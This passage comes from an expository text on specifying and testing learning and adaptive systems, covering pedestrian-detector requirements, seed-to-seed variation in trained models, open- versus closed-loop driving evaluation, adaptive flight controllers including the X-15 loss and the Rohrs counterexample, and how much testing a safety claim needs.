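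Engineers can avoid choosing an absolute number by taking human performance as the standard. Berry, who writes on requirements for AI, uses the terms "humanly achievable recall" and "humanly achievable precision". For a pedestrian detector, recall is the share of real pedestrians that it finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. The standard requires no definition of a pedestrian, but someone has to decide whose performance to measure and under what conditions. A system could also match drivers on average while missing pedestrians whom any driver would see.

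Abeywickrama and colleagues observe that for some systems, such as those that read medical scans, the only task requirement is agreement with observed human behaviour. In breast-cancer screening, automated readers seem to match experts in some trials, but critics argue that they flag too many healthy people to replace the usual reading by two radiologists. A comparison with people therefore needs to cover both missed cases and false alarms, which in the car are missed pedestrians and ghost braking.

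### Requirements on the training data

Gauerhof and colleagues also write 14 requirements for the data. Some are precise, such as the requirement that the box drawn around each pedestrian contain the whole person and be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would. Others rule out irrelevant material, such as types of crossing not found on British roads or images from a camera mounted in a different position.

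Five more requirements concern completeness. They specify a "sufficient" range of surroundings, pedestrians, distances, partly hidden people, and effects of equipment failure. Engineers can turn these into checklists, for example by listing ages, sizes and poses. But a safety argument would still have to show that each range was sufficient, and the requirements provide no test for that.

In the eight-rule example, the data requirement at the start of this section would leave only Rule 2, because it would supply labels for all three unlabelled situations. With real images, there are always more situations to label. Fraunhofer IKS's *Uncertainty in ML safety assurance* (2023), a set of slides from a German research institute, describes a "specification paradox", in which engineers who could not specify the behaviour still have to define the conditions under which the learned function is safe.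 If they base that definition on data from the same source as the training set, it will probably omit the same situations.

### Four types of run-time adaptation

If a system changes itself in operation, its developers must also show that the changes are safe. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Diemert and Weber, 2022) sorts such changes into four types and sets out what the safety case must argue for each.

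| Type | What the system may change | What the developer must argue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only things that do not affect safety-critical functions | The changes cannot interfere with those functions. |
| I | Safety-critical settings, using options defined before release | The system uses only those options. Each is safe throughout the operational design domain, and so is the act of switching. |
| II | Safety-critical settings, using predefined options that are safe only under stated conditions | The system uses only those options and switches safely. The conditions hold while an option is in use, and the system handles any violation safely or violations are acceptably unlikely. |
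| III | Safety-critical settings, using options that nobody defined before release | Evidence from before release makes the adaptation reasonably safe. The system has a suitable way of judging new options, rejects those it finds unsafe, makes each change safely and responds to warning signs. |

Diemert and Weber illustrate the types with a water heater that becomes hazardous if the water leaving it stays above 90 °C for more than two seconds. In the Type 0 version, the heater can adjust its controller freely because a separate monitor shuts the valve and cuts the power in time. In the Type I version, it chooses among ten controller settings that engineers have shown to be safe for any incoming water. In the Type II version, one of the ten settings is aggressive and safe only with fast-flowing water below 2 °C. The heater must first collect enough data to establish with confidence that its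 supply meets those conditions, and then record the new restriction in its own safety case.

In the Type III version, a neural network controls the heating and the system may alter the network. The system tests each candidate network in a set of simulations, adopts it if it passes, and adds the results to the safety case. It also tracks how long the water stays within 5% of the limit. If the total exceeds a threshold, such as 60 seconds in the past hour, the system resets the controller.

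A braking system that chose among ten confidence thresholds would be Type I if all ten were safe throughout the domain, and Type II if some were safe only in daylight. A detector that retrained itself on the road would be Type III. Type 0 is more complicated because learning can affect safety indirectly. Suppose the cruise control learns how closely a driver likes to follow other cars, while a separate, unchanging system handles emergency braking. A shorter gap doesn't change the braking software, but it gives that software less time to act.

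The taxonomy clarifies what developers have to argue, but they may be unable to do so. For a Type I detector, they would need to show that each of ten versions is safe throughout the domain, and showing this for even a single fixed version is still an unsolved problem. For a Type III system, the argument depends heavily on the simulations that the system runs on itself. If none of them includes a person lying in the road, a candidate that follows Rule 8 can pass.

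### Deriving requirements for adaptive aircraft

*Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) examines how the FAA, the US aviation regulator, could approve aircraft software that learns in flight. Its main example is a flight controller that keeps calculating new settings but applies them only when triggered by an event such as a failure or a pilot's command.

Wilkinson and colleagues give two reasons why testing is difficult. The learned settings are real numbers, so even a narrow permitted range contains infinitely many values. Testers may also not know what output to expect, because learning has put the system into a state that they cannot observe. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of testing is "insuperable unless guided by analysis", and that the main problem is writing correct and complete requirements.

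One recommended approach starts with a structured safety case, derives from it the properties the system must have, and turns those into requirements precise enough for mathematical analysis. The requirements should cover when adaptation may begin, what range each learned setting must stay within, and how the system detects a setting outside its range and falls back to something safe.

The example controller has five safety objectives. Engineers must establish during development that the learning is stable and settles on a solution, and the system must keep checking this in flight. The adaptive part may take control only when appropriate, and switching it on or off must not cause a dangerous jolt. It must not adapt to noise, or drift away from a good solution during quiet stretches of flight that give it nothing useful to learn from. One remedy is a dead band, a range of small signals that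 the learning ignores.

This is the most concrete advice available on deriving requirements for a system that learns in operation, but it depends on having a mathematical model. Control theory defines "stable" exactly, and pedestrian detection has no equivalent. Wilkinson and colleagues also leave out kinds of learning that seemed too hard to model. Even for their chosen controller, they say some techniques are missing, such as a way to measure how much of the range of learned settings the tests have covered. They know of no reliable way to tell whether a list of requirements is complete, and they recommend trying the whole method on a real adaptive system.

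### Open challenges and current practice

Incompleteness is also one of ten challenges that Abeywickrama and colleagues describe in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, which grew out of a 2021 workshop of British researchers. Three others concern the specification itself: making it checkable, updating it, and balancing competing demands. Four concern people: specifying human behaviour, adapting to individual users, the social side of security, and explaining the system's decisions. The last two are setting standards for systems whose functions evolve and writing rules that capture the intent behind a requirement.

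Filling a gap can make a specification much harder to work with. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite the verification of an infusion pump, a device that delivers drugs into the body. Because the specification was incomplete, the verification reported a fault that did not exist, and the engineers had to replace the specification with a "much more complex" one. Updating a specification is also difficult, because comparing the text of two versions does not show how the permitted behaviour has changed. For example, deleting the word "upright" from a braking requirement changes what the car must do when a person has fallen over.

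*Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Hezavehi, Weyns and colleagues, 2021) analyses two surveys of researchers in the field, with 53 responses to an online questionnaire and 51 to a second one, mostly handed out on paper at conferences in 2019 and a seminar in January 2020. In the first survey, 17 people (32%) said they dealt with uncertainty systematically, 29 (55%) said it depended on the source of the uncertainty, and 7 (13%) used ad hoc methods. Thirty-nine said they had some way of showing that a system met its requirements under uncertainty, and 32 of them described it. Formal methods made up 37.5% of the approaches described, simulation 12.5%, and testing and experimentation about 6% each.

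In the second group, 36 of 51 (71%) thought that self-adaptive systems could cope with at least some changes that their designers had not anticipated. This support is weaker than it sounds, because seven comments argued that such systems ought to cope as a matter of principle, and one of these added that the field had not yet fully achieved this. When asked what makes uncertainty hard to handle in safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars, 44 (86%) chose the difficulty of providing assurances, more than chose any other option.

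Hezavehi and colleagues surveyed a convenience sample, people who were easy to reach and willing to answer, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field. Survey answers show what specialists believe and which methods they say they use, but not whether those methods work. The respondents were also researchers, whose experience may differ greatly from that of an engineer writing requirements for a production car.

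## Controlled experiments on trained models and adaptive aircraft

Engineers can find out how much an incomplete specification matters by building the same system several times, changing one thing each time, and comparing the results. For a model that stays fixed after training, they can change the random seed, the number that determines the network's starting values and the order of its training examples. No safety requirement covers the seed, so ideally changing it would not affect safety.

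### One training pipeline, many models

D'Amour and colleagues ran the best-known experiments of this kind and reported them in a 2020 preprint and a 2022 journal article. They trained copies of a model that differed only in the random seed or some other small detail, and checked that the copies scored almost equally on held-out data. Then they gave every copy the same stress tests, which are sets of inputs chosen to probe a particular requirement. If some copies did much worse than others, the training data had not determined the behaviour being tested.

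Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. Early in an outbreak, case numbers grow exponentially at the rate *β* − 1/*D*, where *β* is the number of people each patient infects per day and *D* is the number of days a patient stays infectious. Early data can be used to estimate this difference, but not *β* and *D* separately. Suppose the growth rate is 0.2 per day. One model might have *β* = 0.3 and *D* = 10, and another *β* = 0.7 and *D* = 2. Both fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak and the second predicts 4.5%. D'Amour and colleagues found that the starting guess for *D* determined which forecast the model produced.

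For image recognition, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already learned from about 300 million images, for the same task. The stress tests used photographs with artificial damage at the highest of five levels, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

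| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard held-out images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on the standard test. A copy's accuracy on the standard test was also a poor predictor of its accuracy on damaged images. More data and a larger network raised accuracy on every test, but the BiT copies still differed widely on images with changed contrast.

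The seed mattered much less for brightness, so the pipeline constrained some behaviours far more than others. The largest differences for ResNet-50 came from images on which every copy did too badly to be deployed, recognising only about a fifth of them. The ObjectNet result is less dramatic but harder to dismiss. D'Amour and colleagues compared the spread in accuracy with what they would expect if the errors had fallen randomly among equally good copies. The spread was clearly larger than that on ObjectNet, so some copies really were better than others, but on the standard test it was about what chance would produce.

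The medical example is a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies, using different random starting values in the last stage of training, and tested them on photographs from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. The probability that a copy would rank a diseased eye above a healthy one varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test. Some extra variation was likely because the new camera supplied only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard test. A statistical test that allowed for the difference in sample size gave a 0.7% probability of so large a gap in variation arising by chance.

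Two of the ten copies also differed in calibration, which is how well a stated risk matches the share of patients who have the disease. Their calibration was nearly identical on the four familiar types of camera but markedly different on the fifth. A hospital that tested either copy only on the familiar types could not have known how well calibrated it would be on the fifth.

*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) applies the idea to comparisons between models. An earlier estimate was that 86% of medical-imaging papers on classification had a more than 5% chance of wrongly claiming that a model outperformed a rival. The 2025 paper adds the variation between seeds to the calculation, which raises the amount of evidence needed to say that one model is better.

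### Retrained policies for cars and robots

A policy is a function that turns sensor readings into actions, such as steering a car. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Codevilla and colleagues trained a policy to imitate an expert driver in a simulated town, and repeated the training twelve times with different random seeds. They report that the success rate could change by up to 42% in dense traffic and 23% in an empty town. When part of the network started from weights already trained on photographs, the figures were 38% and 4%. In both cases, the success rate varied more when the car could hit people or other cars. Some of the variation arose because the simulator was not fully repeatable.

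Codevilla and colleagues also compared two of these models closely. One often rear-ended other vehicles. The other crashed less and completed more trips, but it tended to stop when nothing was in the way and run out of time. Changing only the seed had shifted the balance between the two hazards in the braking example, missing an obstacle and braking needlessly.

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained four types of policy to pick up a green ball with a cheap robot arm and drop it in a basket. Four copies of one policy, SmolVLA, learned from the same 200 demonstrations with different random seeds. Their errors on held-out demonstrations differed by about 1%. On the real robot, the four copies started moving the arm in 2, 3, 6 and 10 out of ten attempts.

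Ten attempts is a small sample, and even a single copy can give different results when retested. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a companion study of the same robot, retested twelve copies on the same ten ball positions. Each copy's number of successes out of ten changed by 2 on average, and the outcome changed in 40 of the 120 repeated attempts. Cowling's statistical test suggests that the SmolVLA copies differed by more than this kind of noise (p = 0.04). For another policy, ACT, the differences between seeds were no larger than chance could explain.

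Some robot policies vary less between seeds. *HIVE-Bench* (2026) trained policies for simulated kitchen tasks with four vision components and three seeds each. The standard deviation of the scores between seeds was less than two percentage points in every case, and the ranking of the four components never changed. But these scores are averages over twelve tasks, so seeds could still differ widely on a single task.

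Many developers don't measure this variation. *Auto-JEPA* (2026), for example, reports driving results from one trained model, partly because the full evaluation takes a lot of resources to run.

### Recorded data and live driving

Held-out scores have another weakness for systems that steer. Engineers usually compute them with an open-loop test, in which the model predicts what an expert driver did next in a recording, and the recording continues unchanged whatever the model predicts. In a closed-loop test, the model's actions determine what it sees next.

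A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a model makes a mistake with probability *ε* at each of *T* steps, as measured on an expert's recordings. Over a recorded drive, we expect *εT* mistakes. In live driving, a mistake may take the car to a position that no expert would have been in, and in the worst case every later step goes wrong too. The expected number of wrong steps can then be as high as

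$$\varepsilon\,(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1) = \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

With *ε* = 0.001 and ten decisions a second, the expected number of mistakes in a ten-second drive is 0.1 on the recording and up to about 5 in live driving. A car that can recover from small errors will do much better, but the recordings contain few examples of recovery because the expert seldom needed to recover.

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 models to steer through a simulated town, with an automated expert controlling the speed, and compared each model's steering error on recordings with its success in reaching destinations. Among the better half of the models, the correlation was only 0.39 in absolute value, on a scale from 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (one score predicts the other exactly). Two models had similar errors on the recordings,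 yet one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one, usually by turning at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. Such mistakes are brief, so they hardly change an error averaged over hours of driving.

In the same experiment, the correlation rose to 0.77 when the recordings included views from cameras pointing 30 degrees to each side. Those views resemble what a car's camera records when the car has drifted off course, so the test covered some of the situations that a model's own errors would produce.

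*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) repeated the comparison with 82 model variants, longer routes and more traffic. It scored driving by combining distance completed with penalties for collisions and other violations. The two measures that did best in 2018 now had correlations of 0.22 and 0.56 with the driving score. A new measure, which gives more weight to errors where the model is uncertain, reached 0.69. Many of the 82 variants were the same network at different stages of training or with parts randomly switched off, so they amount to fewer than 82 independent cases.

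Newer open-loop tests check whether the planned path would hit something or leave the road, which predicts driving performance in a simulator better than measuring the path's distance from the human driver's path. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compiled published results from open-loop and closed-loop tests. Distance from the human path did not reliably predict the simulator driving score (the rank correlation was −0.36 across seven systems, where a good error measure would be close to −1). The score from NAVSIM, one of the newer tests, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the simulator score across eight systems. However, the correlation was only 0.45 for NAVSIM's collision component and 0.83 for its route-progress component.

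This result reflects the simulator's scoring as much as it reflects NAVSIM. SafeDrive had the best collision result on recordings but came fifth of eight in the simulator, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for driving too slowly. A cautious car can therefore score lower than a more dangerous one, so a high correlation with a general driving score does not show that a test predicts collisions.

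*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example of how much results from the two kinds of test can differ. Gao and colleagues ran several published driving systems in 433 scenes that a simulator had reconstructed from real drives. One system, DrivoR, had scored 93.7 out of 100 on NAVSIM, but it scored zero in 217 of the simulated scenes, mostly because it left the road or its route. Gao and colleagues' own system scored lower on NAVSIM, at 88.5, but failed in only about 35 scenes.

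That comparison favours their system, which they had trained in the same simulator and tuned on those 433 scenes. A fairer comparison is between versions of their own system. The original driver-assistance model, which could not follow a route, failed in 247 scenes. Further training on human recordings reduced this to 91, and adding situations that the model itself had reached while driving reduced it to about 35. When Gao and colleagues removed the examples that showed the model how to correct its own errors, performance fell almost to the level achieved with recordings alone. This is good evidence that missing situations caused many of the failures, and that engineers can supply some of those situations. Training with three different seeds gave almost the same average score.

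The most common failure of Cowling's robot was that the arm never left its resting position. Held-out demonstrations do not contain this failure, because a human demonstrator always moves the arm eventually. The policy with the lowest error on these demonstrations succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. Its error was measured over shorter predictions than some other policies' errors, which made it look better. But even when measured over the same number of steps, SmolVLA and another policy, π0.5, had almost equal errors and succeeded in 38% and 73% of attempts. Among attempts in which the arm did start moving, their success rates were 71% and 73%.

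The demonstrations were at least partly the cause, because many began with the arm sitting still before the operator moved it. Cowling removed these pauses and retrained the worst policy, and its success rate rose from 2 in 40 attempts to 34 in 70. Driving models can fail in the same way by learning that a stationary car usually stays stationary. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* found that this failure became more common as training data grew.

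Open-loop scores are still useful. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a report on work at Waymo, the driverless-car company, found that as models of a single design were scaled up, their scores on recordings and their driving in simulation improved together. A developer can therefore reasonably use recordings to judge whether a new version is likely to be better than the previous one. But the relation may not hold between different families of models, and Cowling's four copies came from the same family and the same data.

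### Controllers that change their own gains

An adaptive controller complicates testing further because its behaviour can change during the test. Aircraft engineers have dealt with this problem for decades in systems much simpler than neural networks.

Suppose an aircraft's nose is too high by an angle *e*. A simple controller moves a tail surface by *k* × *e*, where *k* is the gain. The turning effect of that movement is roughly proportional to the dynamic pressure

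$$q = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho v^2$$

where *ρ* is the density of the air and *v* the speed. The strength of the whole correction therefore depends on the product *kq*. If *q* rises tenfold as an aircraft descends into thicker air and *k* stays the same, each correction becomes ten times as strong. The aircraft overshoots, corrects again and may start to oscillate.

One solution is gain scheduling, in which engineers calculate suitable gains before the flight and the aircraft selects among them using its measured speed and altitude. An adaptive controller instead adjusts the gain according to how the aircraft responds. The MH-96, the Honeywell adaptive controller in the third X-15, kept its gain as high as it could by raising it until the control surfaces began to tremble slightly and lowering it when the trembling became too strong. It therefore did not rely on measurements of the air, which are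 hard to make at the edge of space.

### The loss of the third X-15

The third X-15 had made 64 flights with this controller when Michael Adams took off on 15 November 1967. An electrical disturbance early in the flight degraded the control system and distracted Adams. Near the top of the climb, at 266,000 feet (81 km), the aircraft drifted off its heading. Adams probably misread an instrument and made the drift worse. As the aircraft descended into thicker air at about five times the speed of sound, it went into a spin.

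The aircraft came out of the spin at around 118,000 feet, upside down and diving, but high enough that it might have recovered. The controller then entered a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation in which the tail surfaces swung back and forth and the nose pitched up and down. Dynamic pressure was rising quickly, so the controller needed to reduce its gain, but the oscillation prevented it from doing so. The pitching grew until the aircraft broke apart above 60,000 feet, killing Adams.

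The accident board attributed the loss of control to distraction, a misread display and possible vertigo. It attributed the final break-up to the adaptive controller. Engineers had built the controller to handle large changes in dynamic pressure, and it had done so on dozens of flights, but none of those flights had included this oscillation during a fast descent after a spin.

Four decades later, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) returned to the accident. In an earlier version of the work, Dydek and colleagues had reproduced the X-15's abnormal behaviour in a simulation that combined a detailed model of the MH-96 with a model of the aircraft's movement along and rotation around all three axes. They then designed a modern adaptive controller with a proof of stability, which kept the simulated aircraft under control.

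The reanalysis is strong evidence about the mechanism, because the same controller produced the same kind of failure when the simulated conditions matched those of the flight. It is weaker evidence that the newer controller would have saved Adams, because the engineers knew which failure they had to prevent, and a simulation cannot recreate a disoriented pilot's decisions. The proofs for such controllers also hold only under certain conditions. *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, by Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, combines scheduled gains with gains that adjust themselves, and proves that the aircraft's motion stays within bounds if the commands change slowly enough. Someone still has to show that a pilot's commands in an emergency would change that slowly.

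### A proof that a small lag defeats

The MH-96 had no proof of stability. By the early 1980s researchers had proved some adaptive controllers stable, but Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, used a small example to show how little it took to make one of them fail.

The designer believes that the aircraft, or whatever else the controller is steering, responds to a control signal *u* according to

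$$\dot{y} = -y + 2u$$

where *y* is the measured output and the dot means its rate of change. The designer wants it to behave like a reference model, $\dot{y}_m = -3y_m + 3r$, where *r* is the command. The control signal is

$$u = k_r r - k_y y$$

With *k*<sub>r</sub> = 1.5 and *k*<sub>y</sub> = 1, the match is exact. The controller doesn't know these values, so it adjusts both gains according to the error *e* = *y* − *y*<sub>m</sub>, at a speed set by a positive number *γ*:

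$$\dot{k}_y = \gamma e y \qquad\qquad \dot{k}_r = -\gamma e r$$

The proof of stability uses a quantity *V* that combines the tracking error with the distance of each gain from its ideal value:

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}e^2 + \tfrac{1}{\gamma}\left[(k_y - 1)^2 + (k_r - 1.5)^2\right]$$

Substituting the equations above gives $\dot{V} = -3e^2$, so *V* never increases. The error and the gains therefore stay bounded, and the error tends to zero. The algebra is correct and holds for any bounded command.

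The real system, however, has dynamics that the designer left out. Rohrs and colleagues added a fast, well-damped lag, such as an actuator or a flexible structure might cause. For a signal that varies at 1 radian per second (about one cycle every six seconds), the lag changes the size of the response by less than half a percent, so an engineer could easily overlook it. With the gains fixed at their ideal values, the system is still comfortably stable, and *k*<sub>y</sub> would have to rise from 1 to about 17 before the system began to oscillate out of control.

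Adaptation can raise the gain that far. Suppose the command *r* is constant and the reference model has settled, so *y*<sub>m</sub> = *r*. Adding the two adjustment rules gives

$$\dot{k}_y + \dot{k}_r = \gamma e(y - r) = \gamma e^2$$

A square is never negative, so the sum of the gains can rise but never fall. If the error dies away, as it should according to the proof, the gains settle. But if a small disturbance keeps affecting the measured output, the error never dies away and the gains keep rising. This would do little harm in the system the designer assumed, because that system is stable at any high gain. In the real system, *k*<sub>y</sub> eventually passes 17 and the oscillations grow.

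Rohrs and colleagues showed that a sinusoidal disturbance of any frequency, or even a constant offset, could cause this. A command could also cause it by oscillating at certain frequencies, such as 16.1 radians per second (about two and a half cycles a second), at which the lag makes the real system move in the opposite direction to the one assumed in the controller's design.

A short test could easily miss the problem. The aircraft might follow its commands well for minutes while the gains slowly increased, and its motion would look normal until shortly before it became unstable. Testers would have to monitor the gains as well as the flight path.

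The result was controversial. When Rohrs and colleagues published the journal version in 1985, the editor noted that the paper had already "spurred much discussion" for years, and added a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström. The discussion led to several remedies. A controller can ignore small errors (a dead band, which Wilkinson and colleagues later recommended to the FAA), pull its gains gently back towards a safe value, or keep them within fixed limits. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, uses such limits to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear systems that do not change over time and whose full internal state the controller can measure. Nguyen, at NASA's Ames Research Center, analysed the counterexample with a modified adjustment rule, whose setting has a limit that depends on the kind of uncertainty.

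Engineers have also tested the example in flight. In one set of tests, they deliberately added unmodelled dynamics to a small drone, and a newer type of adaptive controller kept it stable. This is a good use of a controlled experiment because it tests a remedy against a known cause of failure, but it cannot show that the next aircraft will have no other dynamics that its designers overlooked.

### Neural networks that learned in an F-15

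In the mid-2000s NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with neural networks that learned during flight. The networks were meant to help a pilot keep control after damage or a failure, when the aircraft no longer responds as its designers expected.

The design resembled the reference-model controller above. A conventional part of the software calculated the control-surface movements that should produce the response the pilot wanted. The neural networks compared that response with the actual one and added corrections, changing their weights as they did so. The adjustment rule included a term that pulled the weights towards zero, which limits the kind of drift that Rohrs and colleagues had described.

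NASA simulated failures in software because damaging the aircraft would have been unsafe. In one test, the software froze one of the two stabilators, the movable halves of the horizontal tail. This tends to make an aircraft roll when the pilot only wants to pitch, because just one side of the tail responds. In another test, the software changed how the canards (small wings near the nose) moved, which altered the aircraft's stability much as damage to the airframe might. Pilots flew with the learning on and off so that NASA could compare the same failure with and without adaptation.

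With the stabilator frozen and the learning on, the aircraft's response in pitch generally improved. But in formation flying, which demands small and constant corrections, pilots also met a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll, where the pilot's corrections arrive out of step with the aircraft's motion and make it worse. While the networks were adapting to the aircraft under the pilot's control, the pilot was also adapting to the networks.

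Several safeguards protected the experiment from an accident like the X-15's. NASA used the learning system only within restricted speeds and altitudes. Software limited how far and how fast the networks' corrections could change, and the pilot could return to the F-15's conventional controls. The simulated failure also disappeared as soon as the test ended. These precautions were sensible, but they make the flights weaker evidence about real emergencies, in which a pilot may have no fully working aircraft to return to.

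### Learned pilots in the X-62A

In more recent flights, learned software has controlled the manoeuvres themselves. The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has modified so that its computers can imitate other aircraft or hand control to experimental software. In December 2022, software agents flew it in simulated combat in a programme run by DARPA, the US military research agency. The agents had learned largely by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the software repeats a task in simulation and receives a numerical reward for doing well. In September 2023, the X-62A flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, with the two aircraft closing at up to 1,200 miles an hour and coming within about 2,000 feet of each other.

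Safety pilots were aboard the X-62A throughout and could switch the software off, but did not have to during the dogfights. The Air Force also reported that the agents broke none of the training rules that human pilots follow, such as minimum separation. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the aircraft during an AI-controlled mock combat in May 2024. DARPA has since started a programme on air combat at longer ranges. In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab flew a Gripen E fighter with a combat agent from the German company Helsing.

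These flights show that a policy trained mostly in simulation can work in a real aircraft under demanding conditions, which many engineers had doubted. They are harder to use as evidence of reliability. The agents did not learn during a flight, so each flight tested a fixed system. But the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. The flights therefore tested different versions of the system, and earlier flights could not have revealed faults that later changes introduced.

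### From possible failures to failure rates

An experiment needs only one clear case to show that a gap exists. Cowling's four copies of SmolVLA show that almost equal held-out errors do not guarantee similar behaviour, and one counterexample shows that a stability proof may not hold when there is a small lag. Successful tests elsewhere would not refute these results.

The target for the braking system, at most one miss in 100,000 dangerous situations, is a different kind of claim. Its failure rate is a sum over every type of situation *s* that the car meets:

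$$P(\text{miss}) = \sum_s P(s) \times P(\text{miss} \mid s)$$

Controlled experiments estimate the second factor well. Engineers can place a fallen pedestrian in front of the car a hundred times and count the misses. But because they choose how often to do this, the experiment cannot measure *P*(*s*), the share of dangerous situations on real roads in which the person has fallen. The same problem arises with the copies of the retina network that disagreed on an unfamiliar camera. The harm depends on how many clinics use that camera, which no test of the network can measure.

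The first factor may be impossible to estimate for rare combinations of events. To estimate the probability of the X-15 accident before November 1967, an engineer would have needed the chance of an electrical disturbance, a misread instrument, a spin and a limit cycle all occurring on the same flight. Nobody had listed that combination, and the events were not independent, since the disturbance probably contributed to the misreading and the misreading to the spin.

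An experiment can also miss a gap because it trains too few copies of a model. Suppose one training run in ten produces a detector that misses people lying in the road. If engineers train ten copies and test each one perfectly for this fault, the chance that none of them has it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With 50 copies the chance falls to about 0.5%, but training and testing 50 versions of a production driving system would be very expensive.

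## How much testing a safety claim needs

Experiments on hand-picked situations cannot give an overall failure rate. Suppose instead that engineers can draw dangerous situations at random from those the car will meet, run the car through each one and count the failures. A short calculation then gives the number of situations they need to test.

### The 3/r rule

Let *r* be the probability that the car misses any one dangerous situation, and suppose that one result has no effect on the next. The probability of *n* situations in a row without a miss is

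$$(1-r)^n \approx e^{-rn}$$

The target for the braking system is *r* = 1/100,000. A car exactly at that limit would get through 100,000 situations without a miss about 37% of the time, so a clean run of that length is weak evidence. Engineers commonly ask for 95% confidence, which here means that a car at the limit or worse would pass the test at most 5% of the time. That requires *e*<sup>−*rn*</sup> ≤ 0.05, and therefore

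$$n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

The braking system must be tested in about 300,000 dangerous situations without a miss. For a system that runs continuously, *r* is the failure rate per hour, and the test must last at least 3/*r* hours.

Small tests establish very little by this standard. SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all 25 of its simulated encounters. Even if these encounters had been a random sample, they would have supported only the claim that it brakes late in less than about 11% of cases.

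A car can also meet the target but fail the test. If its true miss rate is half the limit, it has a 22% chance of getting through 300,000 situations without a miss. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. Engineers who see one miss can keep testing, but they need about 474,000 situations in total, or 630,000 if they see two.

For an airliner's critical systems, the usual limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate that even at this limit, a system would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft has many critical systems. To support a claim by testing that one system meets the limit, an aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years without a failure.

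*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars, using the American rates for 2013 as the standard. Testing a claim about the death rate would take 275 million miles of driving, or 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

| Claim to support with 95% confidence | Testing needed, with no failures |
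|---|---|
| At most 1 miss in 100,000 dangerous situations | 300,000 situations |
| At most 1 catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours | 3 billion hours |
| At most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| At most 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| At most 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles | 1.6 million miles |

These are minimum distances, because a fleet about as safe as human drivers is unlikely to drive 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock found that the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20%. If their death rate were 20% below the human rate, they would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they are safer.

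### Bug records and redundant versions

Engineers have looked for ways to avoid such long tests. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that the main alternatives require the same amount of testing in another form.

One candidate is a reliability growth model, which extrapolates from the bugs engineers have already fixed. Butler and Finelli used data from an experimental program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.077% after the sixth. They fitted a line to the logarithm of the failure rate and extended it to a typical aviation target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in ten hours. The line implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs. At ten inputs a second, finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Testing finds the most common bugs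 first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it reduces the failure rate by less.

The other candidate is redundancy. Three teams write separate versions of a program from the same specification, and the system follows the majority. It fails only if at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, the probability of a system failure is about

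$$3 \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 3 \times 10^{-12}$$

Engineers could test each version to a failure rate of one in a million, but they can multiply these rates only if the versions fail independently. Without that assumption, the system fails at least as often as any two versions fail together, so engineers have to show that joint failures are rarer than the system's target failure rate. This requires as much testing as the whole system did.

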